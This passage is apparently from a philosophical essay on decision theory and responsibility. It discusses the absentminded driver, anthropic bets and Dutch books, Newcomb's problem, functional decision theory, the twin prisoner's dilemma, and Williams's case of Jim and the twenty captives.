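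Later writers have mostly defended the plan. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) accepts that the driver evaluates his strategy differently once he is on the road, but concludes that the danger of his abandoning it is only apparent. Aumann and his colleagues gave a similar diagnosis. *The not-so-absent-minded driver* (2003) relaxes an assumption of the original model and offers a counterexample, in which the best plan is not best when it is time to act. It also describes an agent who does worse than another agent who has less information.

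### When marginal reasoning supports a bad plan

Worse plans can pass the marginal test too, as the donors' yea did. Wei Dai gave an example by changing the driver's payoffs to 1 for leaving at the first junction, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. The driver should obviously never leave. But suppose his policy is always to leave. Then any junction he comes to must be the first, and if he continues, he will leave at the next one and get 0 instead of 1. So a follower of CDT who expects to leave has no reason to do anything else.

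In this version, continuing with probability p is worth 1 − p + 2p², and the expected marginal gain from continuing is (4p − 1) ÷ (1 + p). This gain is negative when p is 0 and positive when p is 1, so a driver who always leaves or always continues has no reason to switch. The gain is zero when p is 1/4, so the driver has no reason to change that policy either, even though its value, 0.875, is the lowest of any policy.

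The right choice is easy here if the driver counts the effect of his decision at both junctions. Continuing at both yields 2, more than any other choice, wherever he believes he is. The rule that double counts in the original puzzle therefore avoids the error in Dai's version. A driver who follows UDT avoids both errors by keeping to the best plan. He never uses the probability that he is at the first junction, and Dai himself found this omission unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

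The question of how far CDT can match the best plan extends beyond forgetful drivers. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that when the agent makes every linked decision herself, without knowing which occasion it is, any plan that is best beforehand passes the marginal test with SIA beliefs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this to cases in which other people or predictors respond to the agent's policy without copying it exactly. In their proposal, the agent treats anyone whose behaviour depends on hers as running simulations of her, and allows that she may be in one. If she is, her act causes the other person's response, so even CDT should count it.

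In one example, twin sisters Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Dorothea gets 3 if both stay silent, 5 if only she testifies, 0 if only Theodora does, and 2 if both do. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea thinks that if she stays silent with probability p, Theodora will stay silent on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave exactly this way if, on each occasion, she simulated Dorothea three times and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of the simulations did, and otherwise did the opposite.

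There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by SIA she has a 6 in 7 chance of being a simulation. If she is a simulation, her silence may cause Theodora to stay silent, whereas if she is real, it only lowers her payoff by 2. The best plan, staying silent with probability 0.88 (worth about 2.19 to her), passes the marginal test. So do never staying silent (about 2.08) and the worst possible plan, staying silent with probability 0.36 (about 1.68).

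The exact simulation method works only if each dependence can be written as a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities with no negative coefficients. For dependences that are continuous but not of this form, Cooper and colleagues construct a series of approximate problems whose best plans converge on the best plan for the real one. If the dependence also has a slope everywhere, they can define suitable beliefs directly, and CDT then always permits the best plan.

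The proofs assume that the agent can randomise, and that the others' actions at different times are independent once their probabilities are fixed. They also use EDT's measure of a plan, which is the expected value of the outcome given that the agent has that policy. If the others' probabilities can jump as the agent's policy changes, as they might with a predictor who reacts only to complete certainty, then in some cases no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes CDT compatible with the best plan.

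### A bet on a calculator

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a bet that leads to the same double counting as the driver's case, even though the number of people is fixed and nobody forgets anything. A woman thinks a statement of arithmetic is 50 per cent likely to be true. She types it into a calculator that randomly gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, and the calculator displays "true". By Bayes' rule, she should now be 99 per cent confident. Someone offers her a bet that wins her $1 if the statement is true and loses her $1,000 if it is false. She would need to be about 99.9 per cent confident to break even, so it looks like a terrible bet.

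Suppose the universe is so large that it contains N copies of her, all facing the same problem with their own calculators. Because the statement is a matter of arithmetic, it has the same truth value for every copy. Suppose also that she follows EDT and cares about the total that all the copies win. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* quotes Christiano's description of these values, in which he says he cares about the total amount of happiness, "not whether I am responsible for it".

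If the statement is true, 99 per cent of the copies see "true" on their calculators. Their decisions are linked with hers, so if she bets they all do, and together they win $0.99N. If it is false, only 1 per cent see "true", and together they lose $10N. She is 99 per cent confident that the statement is true, so she weights the totals accordingly, gets an expected gain of about $0.88N, and accepts.

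| Belief | Bets she counts | Expected value of betting | Highest odds she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated (99%) | Her own | 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01 | 99 to 1 |
| Original (50%) | All linked copies | 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N = −$4.505N | 99 to 1 |
| Updated (99%) | All linked copies | 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N = +$0.8801N | 9,801 to 1 |

The calculator's display makes the statement 99 times as likely to be true as false. It also means that 99 times as many copies will bet if the statement is true. Counting this evidence once, either in the probability or in the number of copies, gives odds of 99 to 1. The agent who accepts the bet has counted it in both, which gives odds of 99 times 99, or 9,801 to 1, and so a confidence of 99.99 per cent.

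Dividing each total by the number of copies who bet would also remove one of the two factors, since it leaves her with the value of a single bet. Christiano preferred to drop the update. On his view, an EDT agent should start from her original 50 per cent and count the linked copies instead of updating on the evidence. What we ordinarily call updating then describes part of this calculation, and the 99 per cent comes out at the end as the odds at which she will bet. He thought the usual arguments for updating constrain only how a person should bet, or perhaps what she should expect to see next, and do little to settle what an impartial agent should put into her calculation.

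A commenter pointed out that the same problem arises with proofs. Suppose a statement S is true only if two independent claims, each with a 50 per cent probability, are both true. Half the copies try to prove one claim and half the other, and everyone whose claim is true succeeds. A copy who has proved her claim should think S has a 50 per cent chance. But if S is true, every copy has a proof and bets, and if S is false, only her half do. If she also counts the copies, she accepts odds of 2 to 1 against her, whereas under a plan made in advance she would accept nothing worse than even odds. If the solution is not to update, she may have to stop learning from her own proofs as well as from her calculator.

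### Someone who would take the bet

Another commenter accepted the bet and thought the second count was justified, because the decision really does affect how many copies bet. The commenter compared the bet with one in which every copy backs whatever her own calculator displays. In that version, copies whose calculators said "false" lose when the statement is true, and the expected result is a loss of $9.01N. The commenter argued that the original bet does better because only copies who saw "true" take part, so nobody loses if the statement is true.

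A third commenter drew the opposite lesson. If the woman cares about all her copies and can predict what they will do, she should also count the bets of those who see "false", since they will reason as she does and bet the other way. She then refuses the bet. This argument works if every copy is offered a bet, but if the bookmaker approaches only copies whose calculators say "true", there are no other bets to count, and the sum is again $0.88N.

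If one copy accepts such bets on 1,000 different statements, half of them true, her calculator will on average display "true" for 495 true statements and 5 false ones. She wins $495 and loses $5,000. The same happens to all her copies, so caring about them gives her no reason to accept these losses. The commenter is right that more copies bet when the statement is true, but the calculation already gives that case 99 per cent of the weight before counting the copies.

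### A lottery and two Dutch books

The choice of which copies to count can do more damage if the agent can create them. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined someone who has $10 and wants a charity to receive as much money as possible. She can donate the $10, or spend it on a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100. She can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind she likes. Suppose she plans to buy the ticket and, if it wins, to create 1,000 copies who have the same evidence as she has now. Under SIA, the chance that the ticket wins, given this plan, is

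(0.01 × 1,001) ÷ (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 91 per cent.

So an EDT agent who uses SIA expects the charity to receive $91 from the plan, compared with $10 if she donates now. But the ticket wins only one time in a hundred, so the plan brings the charity an average of $1. If she divided the $100 among the 1,001 copies, the plan would look worth about 9 cents, and she would rightly donate the $10. The 9 cents still differs from the true average of $1 because, like the driver, she has changed the number of occasions over which she averages.

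Critics also make a more formal charge, that such agents are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose the agent money whatever happens, though she thinks each one favourable when she accepts it. In a diachronic Dutch book, she accepts the bets at different times. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes one that Briggs published in 2010. In a version with margins of $1, Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins her $17 if the coin lands heads and loses her $14 if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, the researchers offer her another bet that loses her $19 on heads and wins her $6 on tails.

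The Sunday bet is worth an average of $1.50 to her. When she wakes, SIA gives tails a probability of two-thirds, and because she follows EDT, she counts both of the bets she will accept if the coin landed tails. The expected value is 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67, so she accepts. If the coin landed heads, she has won $17 and lost $19, and if it landed tails, she has lost $14 and won $12, so she is $2 worse off either way. She would refuse the waking bet if she counted only one win on tails, or if she kept the probability of tails at one-half.

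Under EDT with a minimal reference class, she would keep the probability at one half. This form of SSA has her rule out only the worlds in which nobody has her present evidence. Conitzer showed that such an agent is also open to a Dutch book if she makes the same decision on occasions when her evidence differs. Some invented bets show how. Beauty wakes twice, without remembering the first waking at the second, and each time finds herself in a white or a black room. It is equally likely that both rooms are white, that both are black, and that she sees one of each.

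When she wakes in a white room, she rules out both rooms being black, so the probability that the rooms differ rises from one third to one half. Waking in a black room has the same effect. Suppose she expects to make the same decision whatever colour she sees, and each time she wakes she is offered a bet that wins $11 if the rooms differ and loses $10 if they match. Counting both awakenings, she expects 1/2 × $22 − 1/2 × $20, a gain of $1, so she accepts. On Sunday she had taken a bet that loses $27 if the rooms differ and wins $15 if they match, which also had an expected value of $1. Together, the bets leave her $5 poorer whether or not the rooms match. If she had counted only awakenings in rooms of the colour she sees, she would have refused the waking bets.

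People have drawn opposite conclusions from Conitzer's result. A commenter on Christiano's post thought it gave a cleaner reason for EDT agents to stop updating on observations altogether, since even this minimal update exposes them to a Dutch book. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* uses it to argue that critics can't reject SIA for allowing Dutch books when their own alternative does too. The commenter's conclusion follows if avoiding a Dutch book is a requirement on beliefs, which *In defense* denies.

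### Whether a sure loss discredits a belief

DiGiovanni's defence in that post is the same as for Beauty's tickets. Beauty can commit on Sunday to refusing the waking bets, but if she hasn't, the Sunday bet doesn't affect whether they are favourable. The possibility that the coin landed the other way once deserved equal weight, but if it didn't land that way, DiGiovanni sees no reason for Beauty to keep acting as if it might have.

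This answers the charge that a follower of EDT who uses SIA must be exploitable, if she gets the chance to commit. It helps the woman with the calculator less if nobody warned her of the bets. She can cite her evidence to defend each bet she accepts, but she will still lose an average of $4,505 over 1,000 statements.

DiGiovanni's stronger argument concerns what the woman should believe. The calculator bet causes trouble only if she follows EDT and cares about her copies. If she were selfish, she would count only her own winnings, update to 99 per cent and refuse the bet. So if the bet gives altruists a reason not to update, a selfish person and an altruist who see the same display should assign different probabilities to the same arithmetical claim. The altruist would also have to change her probability if she became less sure of EDT. DiGiovanni finds it bizarrely ad hoc to adjust one's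 beliefs about the world to suit one's values.

Christiano could reply that the two women don't disagree about anything that matters to them, since both will bet at 99 to 1 and no higher, and he takes an agent's belief to amount to those odds. But, as with Beauty and the calendar, there is a question of fact apart from any bet, and someone who has just seen a reliable calculator display "true" has a poor reason to say the chances are even. She can keep the 99 per cent and still refuse the bet by counting only her own winnings, as CDT recommends. A follower of EDT who thinks her copies will decide as she does can't ignore their winnings, so she can't both keep the 99 per cent and refuse the bet unless she committed herself before looking at the display.

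## Newcomb's problem and the identical twin: is a rational agent to blame for doing badly?

The woman with the calculator loses money because she follows EDT and counts her copies' winnings. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known case where the two theories disagree, followers of CDT predictably end up poorer instead, and they usually argue that this isn't their fault.

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and can take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1 million in box B if he predicted that she would take only that box, or left it empty if he predicted that she would take both.

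| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of CDT reasons that the predictor has already made its prediction, so nothing she does now can change what is in box B. Let q be her probability that it is full. Taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so she takes both.

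To value each choice, a follower of EDT uses the probability that box B is full given that choice. Taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes only box B, and would do so even if the predictor were right just 51 per cent of the time.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories so that they differ in a single term. Let K stand for a possible state of everything the act does not affect, such as the contents of box B, and let V(A, K) be the average value of what act A would lead to in that state. Then

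EDT: value of A = the sum over all K of P(K, given A) × V(A, K)

CDT: value of A = the sum over all K of P(K) × V(A, K).

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith would take one box but feels the appeal of taking both. He borrows an example from Gary Drescher in which the agent has a friend who can see inside box B. If the agent asked which choice would leave her richer, the friend would always say "both".

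### Why the two-boxers aren't rich

If 100 people take only box B, about 99 of them get $1 million each, a total of about $99 million. If 100 people take both boxes, on average one of them gets $1,001,000 and the other 99 get $1,000 each, a total of $1.1 million. One-boxers ask what use a theory of rational choice is if its followers do so much worse.

Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. He thought the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people. James Joyce gave a similar answer in a 1999 book, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In Joyce's example, Rachel takes the $1,000, while Irene refuses it and becomes rich. Rachel admits she wishes she were the type to refuse. But she is wishing for Irene's options, and she still thinks that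 anyone with either set of options should take the extra $1,000.

In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, the two-boxer says it is "not my fault" whom the predictor rewards. Lewis and Joyce also excuse the agent, though in more careful terms. CDT's formula can't provide that excuse, since it contains only probabilities and values. It implies that Rachel should take both boxes, but not whether her small winnings count against CDT. To show that they don't, her defender needs a further rule, perhaps that a bad result counts against a theory only if the person following it could have done better by choosing differently in the situation she was in. Such a rule uses responsibility as a standard for judging theories, which the remark about "avoiding blame for failing" seemed to exclude.

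A causal theorist can accept this without contradiction, because a rule for choosing and a standard for assessing rules serve different purposes. But the standard gives CDT little independent support, because both the standard and CDT's formula treat the contents of the box as fixed. A one-boxer who rejects that assumption in the formula will also reject it as part of an excuse for doing badly.

Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff. He had hoped both sides could agree that a good enough predictor can reward any kind of irrationality. To test this, he imagined a predictor who leaves a million only for people whose choice is irrational by EDT's standard. If the agent believes this predictor will reward taking both boxes, then taking both is evidence of getting the million, so EDT recommends it and it is no longer irrational by that standard. The same is true of taking one box. Such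 a predictor is impossible, so one-boxers can deny that a rational agent could ever expect to be poorer for being rational.

### Giving both players the same chances

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* continues the argument as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe recalls an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Their friend Fred saw a million dollars in one box and $1,000 in the other, and took only the million. Erica's million-dollar box was empty in that game, so Fred ended up richer than she did. She still agrees that he was wrong to leave the $1,000, and says it is unfair to compare their winnings because they had different evidence and so faced different choices. Chloe thinks it is also unfair to compare her own winnings with Erica's, since Erica had more money in front of her.

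Chloe proposes comparing the two strategies when box B is full equally often for both. The averages below assume a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time.

| How often box B is full | Taking only box B | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, as one-boxers find it | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 1%, as two-boxers find it | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Erica compares $990,000 with $11,000, which are in different rows. Chloe compares figures in the same row, and taking both is always $1,000 better.

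Chloe's method has trouble with another game, in which a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time hides $100 behind whichever of two doors he thinks the player won't choose. If she always picks the black door, the money is behind the white door 80 per cent of the time, so she wins $20 on average. With those frequencies unchanged, she would have won $80 on average by picking white. The same is true with the colours reversed, so both choices are irrational by Chloe's standard. Chloe revises the standard to assess strategies that mix the two doors, and concludes that the sign of a rational agent is how much wealth she creates over the long run, not how much she ends up with. This is a more precise version of Rachel's excuse, but Erica can still ask why creating $1,000 should matter more than leaving with a million when the purpose of the game is to make money.

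### Rational agents should win

Yudkowsky replies to the two-boxers that rational agents should win. He accepts that someone may envy another person's genes or cheerful temperament without having made a mistake. But Rachel envies only Irene's choice, which Rachel could have made herself. He also denies that the predictor rewards irrationality, because it rewards anyone who will take one box, whatever their reasons. A being who rewarded only people who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order would, by contrast, be rewarding a particular way of thinking.

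*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a theory that is meant to pass this test. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will too, though neither causes the other's display. Similarly, an accurate predictor has in effect worked out the agent's function in advance. When she imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that he predicted it and left box B empty, so she takes only box B.

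They use another puzzle to separate FDT from EDT. In it, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1 million. Under EDT, as they present it, she should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, because whether she has the lesion, unlike what the predictor predicts, does not depend on her decision function's output. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices her craving already has this evidence, so smoking would add none. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees that the money EDT's followers win in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise.

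Unlike both its rivals, FDT also tells the agent to leave the $1,000 when box B is transparent and she can see that it is full. In a case of Parfit's with the same structure, a driver rescues a dying hitchhiker from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suggest that morality may explain the difference, since a hitchhiker who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved his life. If so, some of the support for paying comes from a duty to the driver and is weak evidence about how to deal with predictors in general.

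Yudkowsky and Soares don't count every bad result against a theory either. They apply their test only to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. If a mind reader gives a million to everyone who follows EDT, a follower of FDT who misses out has done nothing wrong. They justify the restriction by saying that an agent may have no say in which decision procedure she runs, but that claiming she has no say in what she does is a different matter. So, like Lewis and Joyce, they excuse an agent for some results and hold her responsible for others, but they draw the line in a different place. They admit that they have no precise definition of fairness.

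### Which results count

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that whether FDT does better depends on how one measures success. One of the problems they discuss shows how much this matters. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1 million, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT would pay once blackmailed, so she blackmails them all. Followers of FDT would refuse, so she blackmails them only when she makes a mistake, which happens 0.09 per cent of the time.

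| | Would pay (CDT and EDT) | Would refuse (FDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, counting everybody | $1,000 | $900 |
| Loss of someone who gets the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares judge by the first row. Schwarz thinks that somebody who has already received the letter would be insane to refuse, because they can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He would compare theories by how well their followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish followers of CDT generally do better by that test, though he concedes that he can't prove it is the right one.

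In a later post, Schwarz imagines a dinner at which known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and known supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The better meals don't show that CDT is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares can agree, since the host is rewarding people for the theory they hold. But Schwarz denies that they have an independent criterion of fairness that counts the dinner as unfair and Newcomb's problem as fair. A causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the payoff depends partly on a box whose contents the agent can't control.

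Schwarz also describes a case that looks bad for FDT even when we count everybody. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, the man might never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children. A reader objected that the case is inconsistent if the father's choice must match the son's. Schwarz answered that he meant the match to be only likely, and that he saw no sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case.

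Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, raise a more general doubt about choosing norms of rationality by whether they win. They consider several meanings of winning. It could mean never following a plan that is certain to do worse than another, but many incompatible ways of forming beliefs and making decisions meet that condition. It could mean doing well in the long run, but some important choices come only once and can't be undone. A good record helps only if we have reason to think that what produced past successes still applies. And if winning means acting as we already feel one should, then judging norms by whether they win is judging them by our intuitions. They conclude that we also need principles we accept for other reasons, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

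This argument applies to Newcomb's problem too, even though everyone knows how much money each group takes home. We can't tell from the totals whether to compare Erica's winnings with Chloe's or with what Erica would have won by taking both boxes. The goal-only view doesn't settle this either, because Erica and Chloe have the same goal, and neither is trying to avoid blame instead of making money.

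### Playing against an exact copy

Two-boxers can complain that the predictor in Newcomb's problem favours one-boxers, but the twin prisoner's dilemma has no predictor. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, each cares only about her own money, and both know they reason in exactly the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent these payoffs.

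| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation taking the place of the full box, and Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. An agent who follows CDT defects, because defecting gets her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they get $1,000 each. An agent who follows EDT cooperates, because cooperating is excellent evidence that her twin is cooperating too. An agent who follows FDT also cooperates, because the same decision function determines both her choice and her twin's. Twins who follow EDT or FDT therefore get $1 million each.

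Carlsmith thinks a version of this case shows that CDT is wrong. His agent is a deterministic program, so it can be copied perfectly, and both copies get exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself. They are so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time. Yet if the agent wants certain words to appear on the copy's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own.

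His main argument is that CDT goes wrong by giving weight to outcomes in which the two copies act differently, which cannot happen. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the copy will cooperate. CDT then values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But an agent that cooperates should expect $1 million, because its copy is bound to cooperate too.

A causal theorist can reply that the agent's act does not cause the copy's act, so the agent does not control it. Carlsmith answers that in a deterministic world the past also fixes the agent's own act, and we still say that the agent decides. If the agent can choose freely even though only one choice fits the past, he sees no reason to deny that it also controls whatever else must go along with that choice. He means that the agent settles what will turn out to have been true, not that it changes anything. Yudkowsky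 and Soares defend FDT in much the same way, pointing out that CDT also requires a deterministic agent to imagine acts it was never going to perform.

This reply is most convincing for perfect copies. If the copies differ slightly, the mismatched outcomes become possible again, and the case for cooperating depends on how strongly their choices are still correlated. Carlsmith would still cooperate if the correlation were strong enough. Suspecting that it is a simulation can lead a follower of CDT to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but he doubts that the same suspicion would lead it to cooperate with its twin. Each copy wants money only for itself, so it has no reason to help the other, whichever one it is.

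Schwarz still recommends defection for selfish twins. To build agents who cooperate, he would keep CDT and change what the agents care about. If the agent valued her twin's money as much as her own, CDT would recommend cooperating, because that would raise their combined total from $1,001,000 to $2 million when the twin cooperates, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 when the twin defects. This may be good advice for a designer, but it doesn't answer the original question of what a selfish agent should do.

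### Cause, evidence and blame

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a mirror. He touches it and feels the hand of an exact double, who moves just as he does. If he kills a bird with a stone, his double kills one too, and he asks whether he has twice the power he thought he had. The double could ask the same question, and if each controls the other, neither is the other's puppet.

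An act can be evidence of something without giving the agent any power over it. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a prisoner, John, whose captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that has a 90 per cent chance of being red if he will be tortured and a 10 per cent chance if he won't. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. He then forgets what happened, and he is sure he makes the same choice every time. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he does pay, the red light he sees may be one he rigged earlier, so it is weaker evidence of torture and the chance is lower.

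Under EDT, John should therefore pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture. But the captors will torture half of all such prisoners whether they pay or not, and those who pay also lose money. Under both CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the example relies on a view about how John should update on the red light, and that this view is disputed in much the same way as answers to Sleeping Beauty. If their view is right, paying is evidence that John will avoid torture but does nothing to help him avoid it. On FDT's account, by contrast, a twin's cooperation depends on the same decision as the agent's own, so the agent's decision to cooperate is more than just evidence that the twin will cooperate.

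Blame doesn't exactly match either causation or evidence. Sartorio notes that we cause many things we couldn't have foreseen and aren't responsible for, and argues that we can also be responsible for things we don't cause. So a follower of CDT isn't blameless for her twin's defection just because she didn't cause it. But she also isn't to blame for it just because her own defection guarantees it.

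Suppose each twin also finds a stranger's wallet in her room, with $100 in it. If the agent takes the money, her twin will do the same, and two strangers will lose $100 each. An agent who follows EDT or FDT and cares about strangers should count both losses when she decides. Afterwards, a court would convict her of only one theft. Her twin, who had the same reasons and freedom, is guilty of the other. Counting both losses only requires the agent to predict what will happen if she steals, so she can do it without accepting blame for her twin's theft.

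The same distinction applies to the missing million. An agent who defects and gets $1,000 can truthfully say that her twin's defection cost her the million. But this doesn't show that she chose well, because she knew that her twin would defect if she did. Under EDT and FDT, defecting was a mistake.

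## Jim and the twenty captives: responsibility as something the agent values

The twin who found a stranger's wallet could treat her own theft and her copy's theft as equally bad. Many people would mind their own theft more. A goal-only theorist can allow for this by changing the utilities, as with the committee member who was unwilling to vote herself a prize. Philosophers have debated this use of utilities mostly through the example of Jim and the twenty captives.

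In *Utilitarianism* (1973), Smart defends the view that an act's rightness depends only on how good its consequences are, and Bernard Williams argues against it. Williams imagines that Jim, on a botanical expedition, happens upon the square of a small South American town, where soldiers have tied up twenty captives against a wall. The soldiers' captain picked the captives at random from the inhabitants, and his men are about to shoot them to discourage protests against the government. Because Jim is an honoured guest, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one captive himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free. If he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

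A utilitarian will say that Jim should obviously shoot, since one person then dies instead of twenty. Williams thought this answer was probably right, but not obvious, and he didn't think Jim could reach it just by counting deaths. He was more confident that utilitarians go wrong about George, an unemployed chemist with small children. An older colleague can get George a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. Taking the job would therefore slow the research, but Williams thought George should still turn it down.

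### Answering for what other people do

Williams was attacking a doctrine he called negative responsibility, which holds that I am as responsible for what I allow or fail to prevent as for what I bring about myself. He meant responsibility in a modest sense that requires only the ability to reflect on what one ought to do. He thought the doctrine followed directly from valuing only states of affairs, since it then makes no difference whether an outcome comes about through my act or someone else's. An impartial person doesn't give a benefit more weight when she is the one who receives it. The doctrine extends this impartiality to the harms she causes, which count no more than harms caused by others.

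Williams granted that, if Jim refuses, the captives' relatives can truthfully tell him he could have prevented the deaths. But he denied that Jim would have made them happen. Jim could only have done that by making Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he said that Jim's refusal left him no alternative. Describing Pedro's shots simply as an effect of Jim's choice leaves out Pedro's own intentions.

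Williams objected that negative responsibility threatens a person's integrity, by which he meant the connection between what someone does and the convictions around which he has built his life. A utilitarian must be ready to set aside any such conviction whenever other people's plans make that the best way to promote the general good. George would have to help develop weapons he abhors because a stranger is keen to develop them. Williams didn't rely on the distinction between acting and refraining, which he considered too unclear to settle hard cases, and he didn't think Jim could reply that the captives were none of his business.

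This does more to explain what troubles people about both cases than to help them choose. Williams admitted that his points didn't by themselves solve either dilemma. He also asked how far someone's objection to killing people is just an objection to people being killed. If Jim objects only to people being killed, he has the same reason to shoot as anyone else has to hope that he will.

### Blame as a separate act

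Utilitarians can reply that the question for Jim is what to do, and that blaming him afterwards is a separate act with its own effects. J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the other half of the book, took this distinction from Henry Sidgwick and applied it to the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. A. N. Prior had objected that we can hardly hold the blacksmith responsible for the loss of a kingdom. Smart answered that the smith's carelessness was very wrong, because so much harm followed, but that the smith was hardly to blame. He had no reason to think a kingdom depended on one nail, and blaming him might make him so anxious that he would shoe even more horses badly.

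Prior also asked who was responsible if the battle would have gone differently with one more cannon, which someone else had neglected to supply. Smart dismissed talk of *the* responsibility as "a piece of metaphysical nonsense". He would ask whom it would be useful to blame, and in such a close battle it might be useful to blame many people a little. On this approach, someone could think Jim was wrong to refuse and still not blame him, because a horror of killing usually does good.

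Williams objected that blame works partly because people think it is deserved. If they learned that their critics chose whom to blame by calculating the effects, blame would lose some of its force, so Smart's practice depends on keeping people ignorant of it. It is also hard to see how Jim could blame himself while knowing that he was doing it only for the results. These are good objections to Smart's account of blame, but they don't affect his advice to Jim. Nor does that account show that Jim is wrong to care who does the killing, because he can consider this before he acts, without thinking about what anyone will say afterwards.

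A utilitarian might try to account for Jim's reluctance by counting his later distress among the outcomes. But one man's distress counts for little beside nineteen lives, and Williams gave an argument for not counting it at all. If shooting is right before anyone considers Jim's distress, then the distress is irrational by utilitarian standards. Utilitarians have good reason to ignore irrational feelings. Otherwise, if enough people disliked the mere presence of a harmless minority, their discomfort could justify expelling it.

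Counting the distress also misrepresents Jim's objection. He expects to feel terrible because he thinks killing a captive is wrong. A drug that erased his memory of the shooting would prevent the distress, but he would have as much reason as before to object to the killing. To include that objection in the calculation, we need to give a value to the killing itself.

### How heavily a killing must count

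Suppose Jim gives a value of −1 to each killing by someone else and −k to each killing by his own hand. His utility function is then

U = −(k × number of people Jim kills) − (number of people others kill).

Shooting is worth −k to Jim and refusing is worth −20. He should shoot if k is less than 20 and refuse if it is more than 20. At exactly 20 he is indifferent. A utilitarian Jim, whose k is 1, should shoot, and so should a Jim whose k is 10 because he thinks his own killings are ten times as bad as other people's.

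With n captives, Jim should refuse only if k is greater than n. So for any finite k, he should shoot if there are enough captives. If k were infinite, he would always refuse, but then even the slightest chance of killing someone would outweigh any finite good. For example, he couldn't drive an injured captive to hospital, because he might run someone over.

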